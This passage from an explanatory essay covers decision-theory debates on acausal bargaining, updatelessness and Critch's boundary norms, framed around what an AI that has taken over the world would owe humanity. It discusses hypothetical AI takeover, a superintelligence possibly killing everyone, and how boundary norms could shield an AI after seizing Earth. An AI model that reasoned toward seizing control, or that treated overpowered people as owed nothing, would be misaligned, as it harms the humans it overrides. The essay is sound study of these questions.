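The problem is harder for Dai's global bargain, and he wondered whether its terms had to be uniquely fair or obvious for all the agents to settle on them. Nesov's condition was that the bargain must be better for everyone than any deal among a smaller group. Dai thought this resembled the core in game theory, the set of agreements that no group of players could improve on by leaving to make their own. Nesov agreed only in part, since he didn't require the bargain to be stable in that way.

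Requiring that no group could do better on its own rules out some bargains but doesn't select one. Suppose any two of three rulers can gain 90 by trading, and all three can gain 150 together. An equal split of 50 each meets the condition, but so does a split of 60, 50 and 40, and any one ruler could get anywhere from 30 to 60. If all three could gain only 90 together, no split would work, because some pair could always do better by leaving out the third.

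Under the core, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, because the others could do just as well without it. People who have lost control of their world to an AI are in this position, so they would get only what someone else asked for on their behalf.

### How much should an agent forget?

The terms of a bargain also depend on when the agents are imagined to have made it. If they are updateless, somebody has to decide which facts they set aside. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows how awkward that decision is.

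You are a paperclip maximiser, and Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd. If it had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could hold either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put a staple maximiser in charge. Because it is odd, Omega has made one that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put you in charge. The staple maximiser now asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever was in charge should hand over control, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is much better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

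The staple maximiser wants payment for a favour that was never possible, because the digit of pi could not have been different, whereas the coin in counterfactual mugging could have landed the other way. Dai asks whether someone who agrees to pay should also honour the deals they would have made before they knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

One participant first answered that an informed winner owes the loser nothing, because the loser has nothing left to offer. Dai asked him to imagine that Omega had explained the game before he calculated the digit, and had let him replace himself with an AI that would hand over control. Doing so seems clearly right, but then it's strange for the right choice to change just because he has done some arithmetic. The participant changed his mind several times and decided that he didn't know how to think about such cases.

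A later reader found a way to avoid the puzzle. In a large enough ensemble, there should be many similar games, and in about half of them a staple maximiser controls a universe better suited to paperclips. If you, a paperclip maximiser, hand over control of your universe, you can expect staple maximisers that reason as you do to hand over theirs. You would then be trading with agents that exist, and wouldn't have to pretend not to know the value of pi.

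Christiano has no doubt that he should judge his decisions by roughly what he knew in 2012. He is much less sure about going back to 2011, when he was only starting to think about these arguments, or to his first coherent beliefs. He also wonders about going back to a state in which he knew little about his own values or didn't know basic arithmetic.

The answer makes a great difference to what an AI owes people who can't resist it:

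| What the AI sets aside | Whom it bargains with | What people can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody, if it already rules everything it cares about | Nothing |
| Which AI took power | The aligned AI that people might have built | A share that depends on how likely they were to succeed |
| Which species evolved | Rulers descended from any species that might have evolved | A share only if the AI can still identify humanity's successors among them |
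| Which agent it is and what it wants | Everyone, including the people it has overpowered | A share even if they could never have built an aligned AI |

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a paperclip maximiser or humanity. With the same utilities as in the earlier trade, it would do best to give people a quarter of the universe. If it gave itself only a 1 per cent chance of being humanity, it would still give people about one part in 39,000 of the universe, which is vastly more than the Earth. These figures depend on putting both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the same step that was unfair to Oesterheld's millionaire.

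One reader of Soares's argument placed what hope he had in this possibility, though he said it might be crazy. A maximiser that knows it wants paperclips would see the gift as a loss of paperclips. It would have a reason to give only if it were updateless about its own goal, choosing as if it didn't yet know what it wanted. Another reader saw no reason to expect an AI to reason this way before it took over, and thought people would have to build it in. Even if a superintelligence would eventually come to reason this way by reflection, it might have killed everyone by then.

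Agents also can't settle the terms just by ignoring more of what they know. Those with different starting beliefs can still reach different bargains, and one that commits when it knows very little may bind itself to something foolish.

### Norms instead of bargains

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people pay too much attention to bargains between pairs of agents. A civilisation could ask what nearly all distant agents would approve of and do that, rather than look for one partner and work out its terms. Many of them might then reward it. They could also refuse to deal with agents that broke widely shared norms, as countries do when they impose embargoes.

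Critch argues that agents can settle on such norms with proofs, much as two DupocBots do, instead of simulating each other. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and suppose each agent keeps the norm once it can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". A proof of *x* would also prove this conditional, so everyone would keep the norm, making *x* true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the conditional, so every agent keeps the norm. The general result is Payor's lemma.

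Critch suggests that one widely shared norm would be respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it, so aliens following this norm would ask before visiting the Earth. He thinks moral philosophers have long been working out norms of this kind, at least roughly. He also thinks a rule against existing species trying to survive would never catch on, because nearly all of them want to go on existing.

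Payor's lemma shows how agents willing to adopt a norm could all do so. It doesn't determine which norm they will adopt, and the same proof would work for a norm of taking whatever nobody defends. Critch leaves the full argument for boundaries to another occasion.

One of Critch's readers objected that an agent that knew it was the strongest would have little interest in the approval of others, and that less powerful agents would gradually lose interest as they grew stronger. Uncertainty about their rank might hold them back, as in Alexander's story, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel out their power exactly. The reader concluded that the norms of powerful agents would probably count for more. Such agents are likely to want more resources, since acquiring them is partly how they became powerful, so their norms might not be the gentle ones Critch has in mind.

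Another reader asked whether proofs can replace simulations. If an agent can cooperate only with those whose decisions it can prove are linked to its own, it may have few partners. Simulating others was supposed to create new links. The reader conceded that an agent one can prove nothing about might be just as hard to simulate.

Critch doubts that these norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and says that they don't solve the problem of AI safety. A norm of respecting boundaries could even protect an AI that had taken over the Earth. The norm would forbid the takeover, but afterwards distant civilisations might regard the whole planet as inside the AI's boundary and feel obliged to ask its consent before interfering.
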